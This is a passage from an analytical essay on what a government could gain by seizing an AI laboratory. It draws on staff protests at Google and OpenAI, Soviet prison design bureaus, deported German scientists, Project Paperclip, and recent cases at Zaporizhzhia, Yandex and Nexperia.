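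The signatories were fewer than one in twenty of Google's employees, so a small minority can influence a company that wants to keep its staff and has little money at stake. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google has since become less accommodating. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

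During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. In March more than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief as individuals in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

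Both companies nonetheless went on working with the Pentagon, and neither had a mass departure. Signing a letter is easy, and most people who dislike an employer's decision do not resign over it. But these employees objected to particular contracts, while their managers, colleagues and shares stayed the same. A takeover could change all of these at once. The protests of 2018 and 2026 therefore probably understate how many people would leave after a seizure, while the OpenAI letter may well overstate it.

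### Where the researchers come from

Many researchers at American laboratories grew up in other countries. MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank, traced the researchers who had published leading papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and the rest elsewhere. These figures are four years old and record where people studied, not their citizenship. Many who arrived as students are now Americans, so the figures give only an upper range for the share of foreign nationals. jhallard says only that a meaningful share of laboratory staff hold work visas or dual citizenship.

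The US government could lose some of these people in a takeover even if none of them objected to it. It does not normally give security clearances to non-citizens, so if it classified the research, it would have to exclude some of the staff it had worked to keep. Those with another passport can also leave the country more easily, and other governments would welcome them.

### Staff who serve willingly

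All of this assumes that the staff are unwilling, but they might not share their managers' objections to a takeover. In a war, or after a serious attack, many researchers might think the government had a better claim to their work than the shareholders did. Scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, joined the Manhattan Project for similar reasons. Many AI researchers already work on models for national security customers, and Anthropic's managers wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon within their two limits.

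Money could persuade others. The government would have to compensate shareholders, including employees, and a careless settlement would make many employees rich enough to retire. The government could instead offer them extra payments over several years if they stayed, similar to the long-term rewards Manso recommends. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that even coerced workers often earn nearly as much as free ones, so a state could combine generous pay with a ban on joining rivals.

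Pay alone may not be enough. Lockwood (2024) argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that a government can't attract and keep leading AI experts simply by "cutting a bigger check", because working for the government is so different from working in industry. jhallard thinks many core researchers care more about mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million dollars. OpenAI, for example, attracted excellent researchers as a non-profit before it could make them rich. But a state can supply some non-financial rewards too. It could offer more chips than any company could afford, problems nobody else is allowed to work on, and freedom from the pressure to release products.

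Forced work sometimes succeeds. In the sharashkas, the Soviet state made imprisoned engineers and scientists work in design and research bureaus, and they designed aircraft that flew. A government willing to do the same might get useful research even from people who hated it, at least in fields where it could test the results.

Researchers are most likely to work willingly for their own government when it faces a danger they also recognise. They are much less likely to do so if it seizes their laboratory after a quarrel like the one in February 2026, because they would have just watched it punish their employer for a position many of them shared. Some might welcome state control because they want AI development to slow down, but they would be poor recruits for a government that wanted to speed it up. A foreign state that took the laboratory could perhaps count on a few sympathisers. It could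 offer the rest money, but they would risk prosecution at home for helping an enemy.

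## Scientists made to work for a state, from the 1930s to the 1950s

### Soviet engineers in prison bureaus

Under Stalin the Soviet Union imprisoned thousands of its engineers and then put some of them back to work. In May 1930 a secret circular set out how industry and the secret police should use engineers convicted of sabotage, most of which was imaginary. The engineers would work on police premises, with the books, materials and equipment they needed. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, the Bolsheviks did not trust experts who had trained before the revolution but needed them because the younger "red specialists" had much less experience.

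Two aircraft designers, Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich, had already shown that such an arrangement could work by designing a fighter, the I-5, while in custody. It first flew in April 1930, and Soviet factories built about 800. Leonid Ramzin, convicted at a show trial later that year, developed a new kind of boiler for power stations. Around nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia worked on biological weapons in a former convent at Suzdal until 1936.

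The most productive of these prison bureaus, or sharashkas, came out of the purges of 1937 and 1938. In October 1937 the NKVD, the secret police, arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer. Stalin later had him list other people who could help the aircraft industry. One former prisoner remembered 25 names on the list and another 200. Those the NKVD could still find joined Tupolev in Central Design Bureau No. 29, where they slept in barracks under constant guard but did no hard labour.

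Vladimir Petlyakov's group designed a high-altitude fighter there, which flew in December 1939. The next year the air force decided it wanted a dive bomber instead, and gave the group about six weeks to convert the design. The result, the Pe-2, became one of the main Soviet bombers of the Second World War, with more than 11,000 built. Tupolev's bomber, the Tu-2, flew in January 1941, a little over three years after his arrest, and entered service in 1942. The government freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941.

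These men designed good aircraft under coercion, but it is much harder to argue that coercion helped. Sergei Ilyushin, who was never in a sharashka, designed the Il-2 attack aircraft in the same years, and Soviet factories built more than 36,000 of them. The state already had the factories, wind tunnels and test pilots, and Tupolev had led a large design bureau before his arrest. When Stalin put Tupolev and his colleagues to work in prison, he recovered part of the design capacity the state had in 1937.

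The prisoners also had unusual reasons to work hard. The NKVD arrested the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in June 1938 and sent him first to a gold mine at Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he lost half his teeth to scurvy. Of about 600 prisoners at the camp when he arrived in August 1939, only 200 were alive when he left that December. Prisoners in the design bureaus knew that the NKVD could send them to a camp like this if it was dissatisfied. After June 1941, many of them also wanted to win the war as much as their guards did.

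Korolev reached Tupolev's bureau in September 1940, 27 months after his arrest. In November 1942 the NKVD moved him to another prison bureau in Kazan, where Valentin Glushko, a former colleague, was designing small rocket engines to help propeller aircraft take off. The work was useful but modest for two men who had been developing guided missiles and a rocket plane in 1938. They were freed in 1944. The work that made Korolev famous, including the missile that launched Sputnik in 1957, came after his release, so it should not count as a success of the prison bureaus.

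Aircraft designers could not easily hide a bad design, because the aircraft would fly badly. The Gulag also ran medical laboratories, where results were easier to misrepresent. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), based on declassified archives, argues that the camps distorted medical science because researchers had to produce work that pleased their administrators.

### Kapitza's detention in Moscow

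Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist, had worked in Cambridge since 1921 and ran a laboratory there for research on strong magnetic fields and very low temperatures. In the autumn of 1934 he visited the Soviet Union, and the government refused to let him leave. His wife, who had come with him, returned to their two sons in Cambridge. Kapitza had no apparatus, and for a time he talked of giving up physics for physiology.

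After the Soviet government detained the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, it found that it needed his laboratory as well. It built him a new institute in Moscow, and in 1935 it paid Cambridge £30,000 for his equipment. Two of his Cambridge assistants came to help him set it up, and his family joined him. By late 1937 he was doing experiments again. He found that liquid helium, cooled to about two degrees above absolute zero, flows with almost no friction, a discovery that later won him a Nobel Prize.

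*Nature* published Kapitza's result in January 1938. In the same issue, Jack Allen and Don Misener reported a similar finding from the Cambridge laboratory he had left, which had used the Soviet money to replace the equipment it sold. After three years and considerable expense, the Soviet Union had caught up with the laboratory it had taken Kapitza from. That was still a large gain for a country that had had no comparable laboratory in Moscow.

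Kapitza was a captive only in that he could not go abroad. He chose his own research and staff, and he wrote frank letters to Stalin. When the NKVD arrested the theorist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitza told the government that he needed Landau to explain the behaviour of liquid helium. Landau came out of prison after a year and produced the theory in 1941.

The arrangement broke down when the state gave Kapitza a task he disliked. In August 1945 Stalin put him on the committee in charge of the atomic bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD. Kapitza complained to Stalin that Beria did not understand physics and asked to resign. In 1946 he lost his institute, and for the following years he worked in a small laboratory at his country house. The Soviet Union was able to build the bomb without him only because it had other good physicists.

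### The deportation of October 1946

The purges had also damaged the Soviet Union's rocket programme. In January 1938 the NKVD shot the director of the main rocket institute, Ivan Kleymenov, and his deputy, Georgy Langemak. The institute turned mostly to solid-fuel rockets for the artillery, while German engineers at Peenemünde developed the V-2, the first large guided missile with a liquid-fuel engine. *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019) describes an early Soviet lead in rocketry that the purge undid, and credits captured Germans with helping the country catch up.

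At first the Germans worked in Germany. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist from Peenemünde, took charge of hundreds of other Germans in the Soviet zone. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, he first had to write a detailed report on the research at Peenemünde, and his staff's main job was to produce a full set of V-2 drawings and restart production. Soviet engineers, including Korolev, worked alongside the Germans and learned how the missile worked.

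On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a secret decision to move all of this to the Soviet Union. Early on 22 October, Soviet troops woke more than 2,000 specialists in aircraft, rockets, optics and other fields, and put them on trains with their families and furniture. The operation was named Osoaviakhim after a Soviet society that trained civilians for defence. Beria's organisation already had "considerable experience" of deporting whole peoples within the Soviet Union, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*.

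About 150 of the deported Germans were rocket specialists. Most of them ended up on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, where the plague researchers from Suzdal had gone ten years earlier. The Germans could not leave the island without an escort, but they were well paid by Soviet standards, and a few earned as much as Korolev.

In the autumn of 1947 Soviet and German engineers together launched eleven V-2s from a range near the Volga. When one of the first missiles flew far off course, German specialists traced the fault to the guidance system, and the government paid them a bonus. A year later Soviet engineers successfully launched the R-1, a copy of the V-2 made in Soviet factories.

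After that, Gröttrup's group designed several longer-range missiles, none of which the Soviet Union built. Officials kept the Germans away from the factories and test ranges where Soviet engineers were learning what worked. The group sent designs but received little information in return, so its work gradually fell behind. By the end of 1953 most of the Germans had gone home.

Historians still disagree about how much Korolev took from the German designs that his government declined to build. According to the publisher's description of *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by Gröttrup's colleague Albring, documents from Russian archives point to a larger German contribution than Russians had admitted. Korolev's team certainly read the German reports, but it was that team that spent the next decade building and testing missiles. On 21 August 1957, after three failures, it successfully launched the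 R-7, the first intercontinental missile, almost four years after the last large group of German rocket engineers had left.

Deportation therefore helped the Soviet Union work somewhat faster at first, when both sides knew exactly what they were trying to make and had working examples to take apart. It helped much less once the goal was a missile that nobody had yet designed. Soviet secrecy, rather than coercion, may be partly to blame, because even volunteers would have struggled to improve a rocket without seeing its test results.

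### Uranium and centrifuges

Soviet nuclear physicists also wanted German help. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (January 1957) states that the Soviet Union came out of the war with too few scientists and facilities to run an atomic programme on its own. German physicists had not built a bomb or a working reactor, but Lowenhaupt notes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that they understood most of reactor theory and had experience producing and casting uranium metal.

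Nikolaus Riehl had much of that experience from his work as scientific director of the Auergesellschaft, the Berlin company that refined uranium for the German programme. In 1945 Soviet officers took him to Elektrostal, east of Moscow, to develop an industrial process for making uranium pure enough for a reactor. About a dozen Germans worked with him, several of them prisoners of war. Soviet troops had also found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the bomb project, reportedly thought this had saved him a year.

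Kurchatov's first reactor started in December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Riehl received a Stalin Prize, the title of Hero of Socialist Labour and a country house. He still asked to go home, and did so in 1955 after three years in a sort of quarantine, away from secret work.

The size of the German contribution has been in dispute ever since. In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Oleynikov (2000) recalls that some Americans in the 1950s thought the Russians owed their achievements mainly to a few captured Germans. Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons centre, concluded that the Soviets did not need German help to build a bomb but that it "certainly accelerated" their work, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025). That seems fair, because the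 Soviet project also had its own capable physicists and American designs from its spies, and Riehl's group handled one stage of a very large industrial effort.

Another group of prisoners did more original work, on the gas centrifuge. A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, which is slightly lighter than the more common uranium-238. In principle, a centrifuge can separate them by spinning uranium in gas form, so that the heavier atoms gather near the wall. American engineers had tried this during the war but dropped it in favour of other methods, because their centrifuges were unreliable at the necessary speeds.

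Max Steenbeck, a physicist from Siemens, was in poor health in a prison camp when Soviet officials recruited him. At an institute in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, he led a team that included Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer and fellow prisoner of war. Over about seven years they developed a light, short centrifuge whose rotor spun on a thin needle, with a magnet holding the top in place without touching it. This design had very little friction, so the rotor could spin extremely fast for a long time on little power.

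By 1953 Soviet engineers in Leningrad had taken over the project. They improved the design and opened a large centrifuge plant in the early 1960s. Steenbeck and Zippe went home in 1956, as officials had promised they could if they succeeded. Zippe could not take any papers, so from 1958 he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia. Versions of his design now enrich most of the world's reactor fuel.

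This is the best evidence that a state can get new technology from captives, not just help in copying existing technology, but several facts qualify it. Steenbeck's team had considerable freedom in how it approached the problem, and its members expected success to send them home. The authorities could judge whether the machine was improving by a single number, the degree of separation. A full-size plant was not running until about fifteen years later, and the first Soviet bombs did not depend on the technology.

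Up to 26 German scientists worked alongside Soviet prisoners and exiles at Laboratory B, a nuclear research institute in the Urals. *German Specialists in Soviet Atomic Project* (Guskova, 2012) describes the role of Soviet citizens sentenced to prison for working in Germany during the war. One of them was Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, a world-renowned geneticist. Avraami Zavenyagin, the official who ran the institute, had wanted him from the start, but another part of the system sent him to a camp in Kazakhstan. By the time Zavenyagin got hold of him in 1947, hunger had permanently damaged his eyesight. He then received a comfortable house and a department to run.

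### Laboratories under German occupation

Germany controlled two of Europe's most important physics laboratories during the war and got very little from either. When German troops reached Paris in June 1940, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory at the Collège de France was among the world leaders in nuclear fission research. But two of his main collaborators, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had already left for England with nearly all the world's stock of heavy water, a rare material useful in reactors. Joliot-Curie stayed, and when German officers questioned him, he told them the heavy water had gone on a ship he knew had sunk.

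The Germans most wanted Joliot-Curie's cyclotron, which was not yet working. Wolfgang Gentner, the German physicist in charge, had worked with Joliot-Curie before the war and privately agreed with him that the laboratory would do no weapons research. The German group needed more than a year to get the cyclotron running, and then used it for basic experiments. In 1942 Gentner's superiors recalled him, apparently because they thought him too friendly to the French. Joliot-Curie joined the Resistance and in August 1944 made petrol bombs in his laboratory for the Paris uprising.

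In Denmark, Niels Bohr's institute kept working more or less normally for the first three years of the German occupation. In September 1943 Bohr, whose mother came from a Jewish family, learned that the Germans were about to arrest him, and he escaped by boat to Sweden. He was soon advising the Americans at Los Alamos. German military police occupied the institute that December, and officials considered sending its cyclotron to Germany or bringing in German physicists to run it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg inspected the institute in January 1944 and helped persuade the officials to return it to the Danes, which they did in early February.

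These cases don't clearly show that coercion fails, because Germany barely tried it. The occupiers did not give the scientists in either laboratory a weapons task and punish them for failing. They may have thought it pointless, since Joliot-Curie and Bohr were both famous and could have misled any official sent to supervise them. By 1942 the German government had also decided against a large effort to build a bomb, so it had little use for the best nuclear physicists in France and Denmark.

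The German occupiers got more from a factory, the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in Norway, where they increased the output of heavy water several times over. Workers there could not easily blame low output on the difficulty of research, because the plant's production could be measured in kilograms a month. Even so, the engineer Jomar Brun slowed production by putting oil in the equipment. Norwegian saboteurs destroyed part of the plant in February 1943 and sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock a year later.

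Paris and Copenhagen are probably closer precedents than Gorodomlya for a foreign state taking over an AI laboratory. In both cities, the leading scientists had time to escape or to send their most valuable material away, and those who stayed were surrounded by sympathisers. The Soviet Union avoided both problems by moving its captives to places where they knew nobody and could not speak the language.

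### Paperclip and the worth of documents

The United States took German scientists too, but relied much more on contracts. Project Overcast, approved in July 1945, at first allowed the military to bring specialists over temporarily. The programme became Project Paperclip in March 1946 and brought in more than 1,500 people over the following years. Wernher von Braun and about 120 of his colleagues from Peenemünde went to an army base in Texas and helped launch captured V-2s.

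They were not entirely free. At first they could not leave the base without an escort, and many had reason to fear unemployment, prosecution or the Soviets if they refused to come. But they had signed contracts, their families soon joined them, and most became American citizens in the 1950s. Recruiting them was also a serious moral compromise. O'Reagan recounts that some of the physicians America took in had experimented on prisoners, and that the rocket engineers had at the least been willing to work in facilities staffed by enslaved labourers.

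The American group did far more than Gröttrup's. Von Braun's team designed the army's Redstone missile and the rocket that launched the first American satellite in January 1958. It later designed the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. But willing service was not the only difference between the groups, because von Braun had brought over most of the senior engineers from Peenemünde, while the Soviets had only a few. The Soviet Union still launched the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite, and by then its own engineers mattered more than any Germans it had held.

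Both countries, along with Britain and France, also collected a huge number of German documents. American teams screened about three billion pages from German factories and research institutes and turned tens of millions of them into reports for sale to businesses, so that in principle any company could use German methods without hiring a German. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) examines what happened to this material in the three Western countries and finds that in most fields the transfer of technology was never completed. Firms collected the information but did not adapt and use it.

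O'Reagan's main explanation is that the reports left out what German engineers knew from practice. Robert Oppenheimer said in 1948 that the best way to send information was to "wrap it up in a person". Investigators repeatedly found that they had to work beside Germans for some time before they could use a technique. The British responded by sending more people to Germany. By one estimate, more than 4,000 investigators went between July 1945 and February 1946, though small firms often could not afford to send anyone.

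The French tried placing students in German laboratories and factories. CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, calls the French efforts fruitful on its page about O'Reagan's later book, and contrasts them with the British and American reports, which their own users found relatively ineffective. But O'Reagan says in his dissertation that the students were a complete failure as intelligence agents. He thinks France did best in the long run because it helped rebuild German research and so gained lasting partners.

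Some firms did gain from the documents alone. One manufacturer said a single report had saved him $140,000, and Goodyear, the tyre company, expected another to save it at least $20,000 in research. German work on jet aircraft and submarines was valuable to the military. In October 1945 a *Daily Express* journalist valued the whole haul at £100 million for Britain, but admitted he could as easily have said £1 billion.

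The disappointment may also have had causes other than missing know-how. Rival agencies duplicated each other's work, and reports took too long to reach people who might have used them. American industry was often already ahead of German industry, so even a perfect description of German practice would have taught it little. A state that seized an AI laboratory's records could expect to gain more from them if it was well behind than if it already had an equally good laboratory.

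### The missing engineers

Accounts of the sharashkas usually focus on Tupolev and Korolev, who survived and became famous. But the NKVD shot Konstantin Kalinin, another leading aircraft designer, in 1938. It also shot Lev Shubnikov, whose low-temperature laboratory in Kharkov had been doing some of the best work in the world on superconductors, metals that carry current without resistance. Nobody can know how much these men would have produced, but even with the Pe-2 and the Tu-2 counted as gains, the Soviet state almost certainly lost more than it gained by arresting its engineers.

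A state that took over an AI laboratory could try to detain its researchers and make them work without harming any of them, and so avoid a purge. The Soviet record suggests that this is difficult. Prisoners were willing to work in a sharashka, or prison design bureau, in large part because they feared the camps, and the fear was credible because the camps were full. Korolev had dug for gold in a camp before the police who sent him there put his skills to use.

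The written record has other biases. Soviet officials had reason to understate the Germans' contribution, while Germans who had returned home had reason to overstate it or to stress how little choice they had. Anyone who worked badly on purpose was unlikely to tell the NKVD, and a failed design in an archive does not show how hard its author tried. Historians have also written less about projects that produced nothing, so the known sharashkas were probably more productive than the average one.

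### What the successful cases had in common

In nearly every success, the authorities could tell from a simple test whether the work was good. A bomber had to reach a certain speed with a certain load, and uranium had to be pure enough to sustain a chain reaction. Where officials had to rely on the researchers' own reports, as in the Gulag's medical laboratories, the researchers told them what they wanted to hear.

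Many of the captives also knew that what they were trying to build was possible. Gröttrup's engineers had seen the V-2 fly, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that an atomic bomb would work. This made it easier to plan the work and harder to pass off a lack of effort as bad luck. Steenbeck's work on the centrifuge and Kapitza's on helium were exceptions, possibly because both men had unusual freedom in how they worked. Threats seem to have been enough to make people copy existing technology, but they produced little invention unless the state also let the inventors work as they chose.

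The state usually combined threats with rewards, so there is no way to measure how much either achieved by itself. The prisoners of Bureau No. 29 could win their freedom, and several later won Stalin Prizes. Riehl had a country house, and Steenbeck and Zippe had been promised that they could go home. Generous treatment was not always enough, since Kapitza gave up his institute rather than work under Beria.

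The Soviet Union could also use what its captives made because its own engineers were ready to take over the work. Korolev's engineers learned the V-2 in Germany before they had to build it at home, and the Leningrad engineers kept improving Steenbeck's centrifuge after he stopped working on it. A state without such engineers would have depended on its prisoners to maintain what they had built.

An AI laboratory under duress would meet some of these conditions quite well. Officials could measure a finished model's capability with benchmarks and practical trials, so they would not have to rely on the researchers' account. If the state was behind, its captive researchers could aim at a level that rivals had already reached, but researchers in the world's best laboratory would have no such target, and officials would again find it hard to tell failure from sabotage.

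Speed is a greater difficulty. The Soviet Union first flew its own copy of the V-2 two years after deporting the rocket engineers and more than three years after the war ended. A delay that long would leave a language model far out of date.

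## Seized and state-directed technology organisations since 2022

Since 2022, states have taken control of a nuclear power plant, a chipmaker and Russia's largest internet company, which had its own AI researchers. None was a frontier laboratory, but all relied on skilled staff and external suppliers. Outsiders can also check some of what the states obtained.

### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, on 3 and 4 March 2022. Ukrainian staff kept running it under armed guard, and it supplied Ukraine's grid for much of the next six months. But its six reactors, with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts, have generated no electricity since 11 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026). Nuclear Engineering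 International reported that President Putin signed a decree in October 2022 transferring the plant to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

Rosatom brought in its own people but also needed staff who knew the plant. The occupiers pressed these workers to take Russian passports and sign new contracts, and set several deadlines, the last on 1 January 2024. A month later they barred everyone who still worked for Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that had run the plant. About 11,500 people worked there before the war. By February 2024 the Russian operator employed 4,500 and was considering another 940 applications, according to an AFP report in the Manila Bulletin.

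Some of the pressure was violent. Energoatom says that at least one employee died after a beating in a police station, and that ten are serving Russian prison sentences of five to 25 years. The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) reports Energoatom's count that only 22 of the 159 specialists licensed to operate the reactors remained in April 2026. But Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that month that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". A reactor in cold shutdown produces no power and needs much less attention than a running one.

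Energoatom and Grossi may both be right. Energoatom presumably counts only operators whose licences it recognises, while the Russian managers have authorised others. The IAEA's *Update 211* (2024) describes control-room operators training on simulators for reactors other than their own. The plant could then authorise them for all six, which would let fewer people cover more reactors. Nobody has tested whether the present staff could run the plant at full power.

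Even a full staff could not have restarted the plant safely. It used to take its cooling water from a reservoir on the Dnipro, which drained when the Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023. Its operators have since drilled 11 wells. Grossi said in February 2024 that these supplied enough water for reactors in shutdown but were not a lasting solution, especially if the plant resumed producing electricity, according to the IAEA.

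The plant's connection to the grid is even worse. A reactor needs outside electricity to cool its fuel, and power lines to carry away what it generates. Zaporizhzhia had ten outside lines before the war and now depends on one, according to The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026), a Russian-language report on the plant's diesel shortage. That line failed on 25 November 2026, and the plant switched to emergency generators for the 28th time in the war. Report.az's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026) adds that the managers turned off the heating in freezing weather to save generator fuel. Engineers repaired a second, larger line in June, but fighting damaged it again.

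War damage is therefore enough to explain why Russia has had no commercial output from the plant. The last reactor also stopped before Putin's decree and the ban on Energoatom's staff, so those measures cannot have caused the stoppage. The plant is useful evidence of what coercion can achieve, because Russia kept or recruited enough people to look after six idle reactors for more than four years. That work is closer to keeping an old AI model in service than to training a new one.

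### The division of Yandex

Yandex is the closest case to an AI laboratory being divided under state pressure. It ran Russia's leading search engine and built self-driving cars, a cloud service and language models. In November 2021 one of its supercomputers ranked nineteenth in the world. Its parent company, Yandex N.V., was Dutch and traded on Nasdaq in New York.

The Russian state had some power over Yandex before the invasion of Ukraine. Under a 2019 agreement, a foundation set up to protect the public interest held a "golden share", which let it block the sale of large stakes and the transfer of important technology or users' data. After the invasion, Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares. The European Union imposed sanctions on Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, who resigned as chief executive. Yandex sold its news service to VK, a rival controlled by state-linked companies.

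Thousands of Yandex employees left Russia in 2022, many for the company's offices in countries such as Israel and Serbia. That December, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had gone abroad and not returned.

Yandex's Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., also decided to leave Russia, but a Russian government commission had to approve the sale, and its rules required a discount of at least half the market value. In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, to a group of the company's managers and Russian investors, including a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. The sale was completed in July and covered businesses that brought in more than 95 per cent of the group's revenue and employed about 95 per cent of its staff.

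Yandex N.V. kept an AI cloud business, a self-driving car company, a firm that prepares training data, an online school and a data centre in Finland. About 1,300 people stayed with it. It renamed itself Nebius and concentrated on renting out Nvidia chips. American companies badly needed the skills of its engineers, some of whom had built Yandex's data centres. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft with computing capacity, and two months later it signed one worth about $3 billion with Meta.

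The Russian company, Yandex, did well commercially. Its revenue grew by 37 per cent in 2024, and it still runs Russia's main search engine. Its record in AI is more mixed. In June 2022 it published the weights of a 100-billion-parameter language model, then among the largest anyone could download. It built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, from the weights of a model by the Chinese company Alibaba instead of training one from scratch.

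The departure of staff may only partly explain this, because the United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia. Training costs rose so steeply in these years that most companies outside the United States and China fell behind, including many that no government had interfered with. Alibaba's model was also free, and Yandex needed much less computing by using it. Nobody can say how much Yandex would have achieved with the same chips and a full staff.

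Nebius has become a supplier to AI laboratories, with money from the sale and from new investors, at a time when demand for chips far exceeded supply. Its success therefore does not show that the emigrants would have trained a frontier model either. Russia wanted control over news and personal data more than it wanted better AI, and it got that control. It also kept most of the staff and an already profitable business. But it lost a team that became valuable to American AI companies within 18 months, and Yandex's models remained well behind the best American and Chinese ones.

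### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, shows what can happen when a state takes control of a company whose operations are partly in another state. Nexperia makes more than 110 billion simple parts a year, such as diodes and transistors, and carmakers use them in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, in Hamburg and Manchester. But about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan in southern China that packages and tests the finished chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

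On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia decisions that might harm its future as a European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government said it was worried about serious failings in the company's management and wanted to keep essential knowledge and production in Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

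Neither the minister nor the court had any power in Dongguan. China banned exports of some Chinese-made Nexperia components on 4 October. Two weeks later the Chinese unit told its employees to take instructions only from local managers, as Caixin reported in *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). There were rumours that headquarters would stop paying them, but one employee said their wages had arrived on time.

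Headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. It told customers in a letter dated 29 October that the local managers had not met the agreed payment terms, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia halts wafer supplies to China* (2025). The Dongguan plant, which was the main packaging site for the European wafers, lost its usual supply, and those wafers could no longer be packaged there. Honda temporarily stopped production at factories in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*.

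The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after China began allowing exports again. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called China's measures "a show of goodwill". But Wingtech did not regain control, because the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company's management. According to Just Auto, the court said the split had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk.

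Headquarters has tried to make the Chinese managers obey, with little success. In May 2026 Nexperia (2026) accused them of refusing payments to other parts of the company, opening unauthorised bank accounts and taking the corporate seals. A Chinese company's seal makes a document binding, so whoever holds it can act in the company's name. Two months earlier, headquarters had disabled the office accounts of all employees in China. China's commerce ministry said this seriously disrupted production, while headquarters denied it had affected the Dongguan plant, according to Reuters' *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again* (2026).

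The same measure would harm an AI laboratory more than a packaging plant, because the laboratory's researchers depend on remote access, while the plant's workers use machines on site.

The Chinese unit began looking for domestic wafers in late 2025, and the first reached trial production in July and August 2026. They are 12 inches across, larger than the ones they replace, so each yields more than twice as many chips. The unit's head told Yicai that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, a factory that had lost its main supplier needed about a year to replace it. However, Nexperia's products are far simpler than the advanced chips TSMC makes, and China already had companies that could make the wafers.

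By November 2026 Nexperia had in effect split in two. The managers appointed by the Dutch court were adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech says it refused their proposal that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the Dutch court ordered Wingtech on 11 November to stop obstructing the managers or face fines of up to €300 million. A court in Dongguan had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia's headquarters is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, partly for building a competing supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

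The Dutch state achieved part of what it wanted, since the European factories and research centres remain outside Wingtech's control. But it lost access to the Dongguan plant, which had handled most of the company's shipments, and gave that plant's managers a reason to become a competitor. The Dutch order was only partly to blame for the immediate shortage, much of which came from China's export ban. Still, the minister had little reason to expect China to let him control the Dongguan plant. Any government would face the same difficulty if it took over a laboratory with staff or data centres in a country that opposed the takeover.

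### How China directs its AI companies

China's government can influence an AI company at almost every stage without owning it. Many private companies have a Communist Party committee, which gives officials a channel to the managers. State bodies also sometimes buy a tiny "special management share". In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

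Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Registration mainly restricts what a model may say to the public. It can delay a product or force its developers to retrain the model, but it doesn't determine which training methods they try next.

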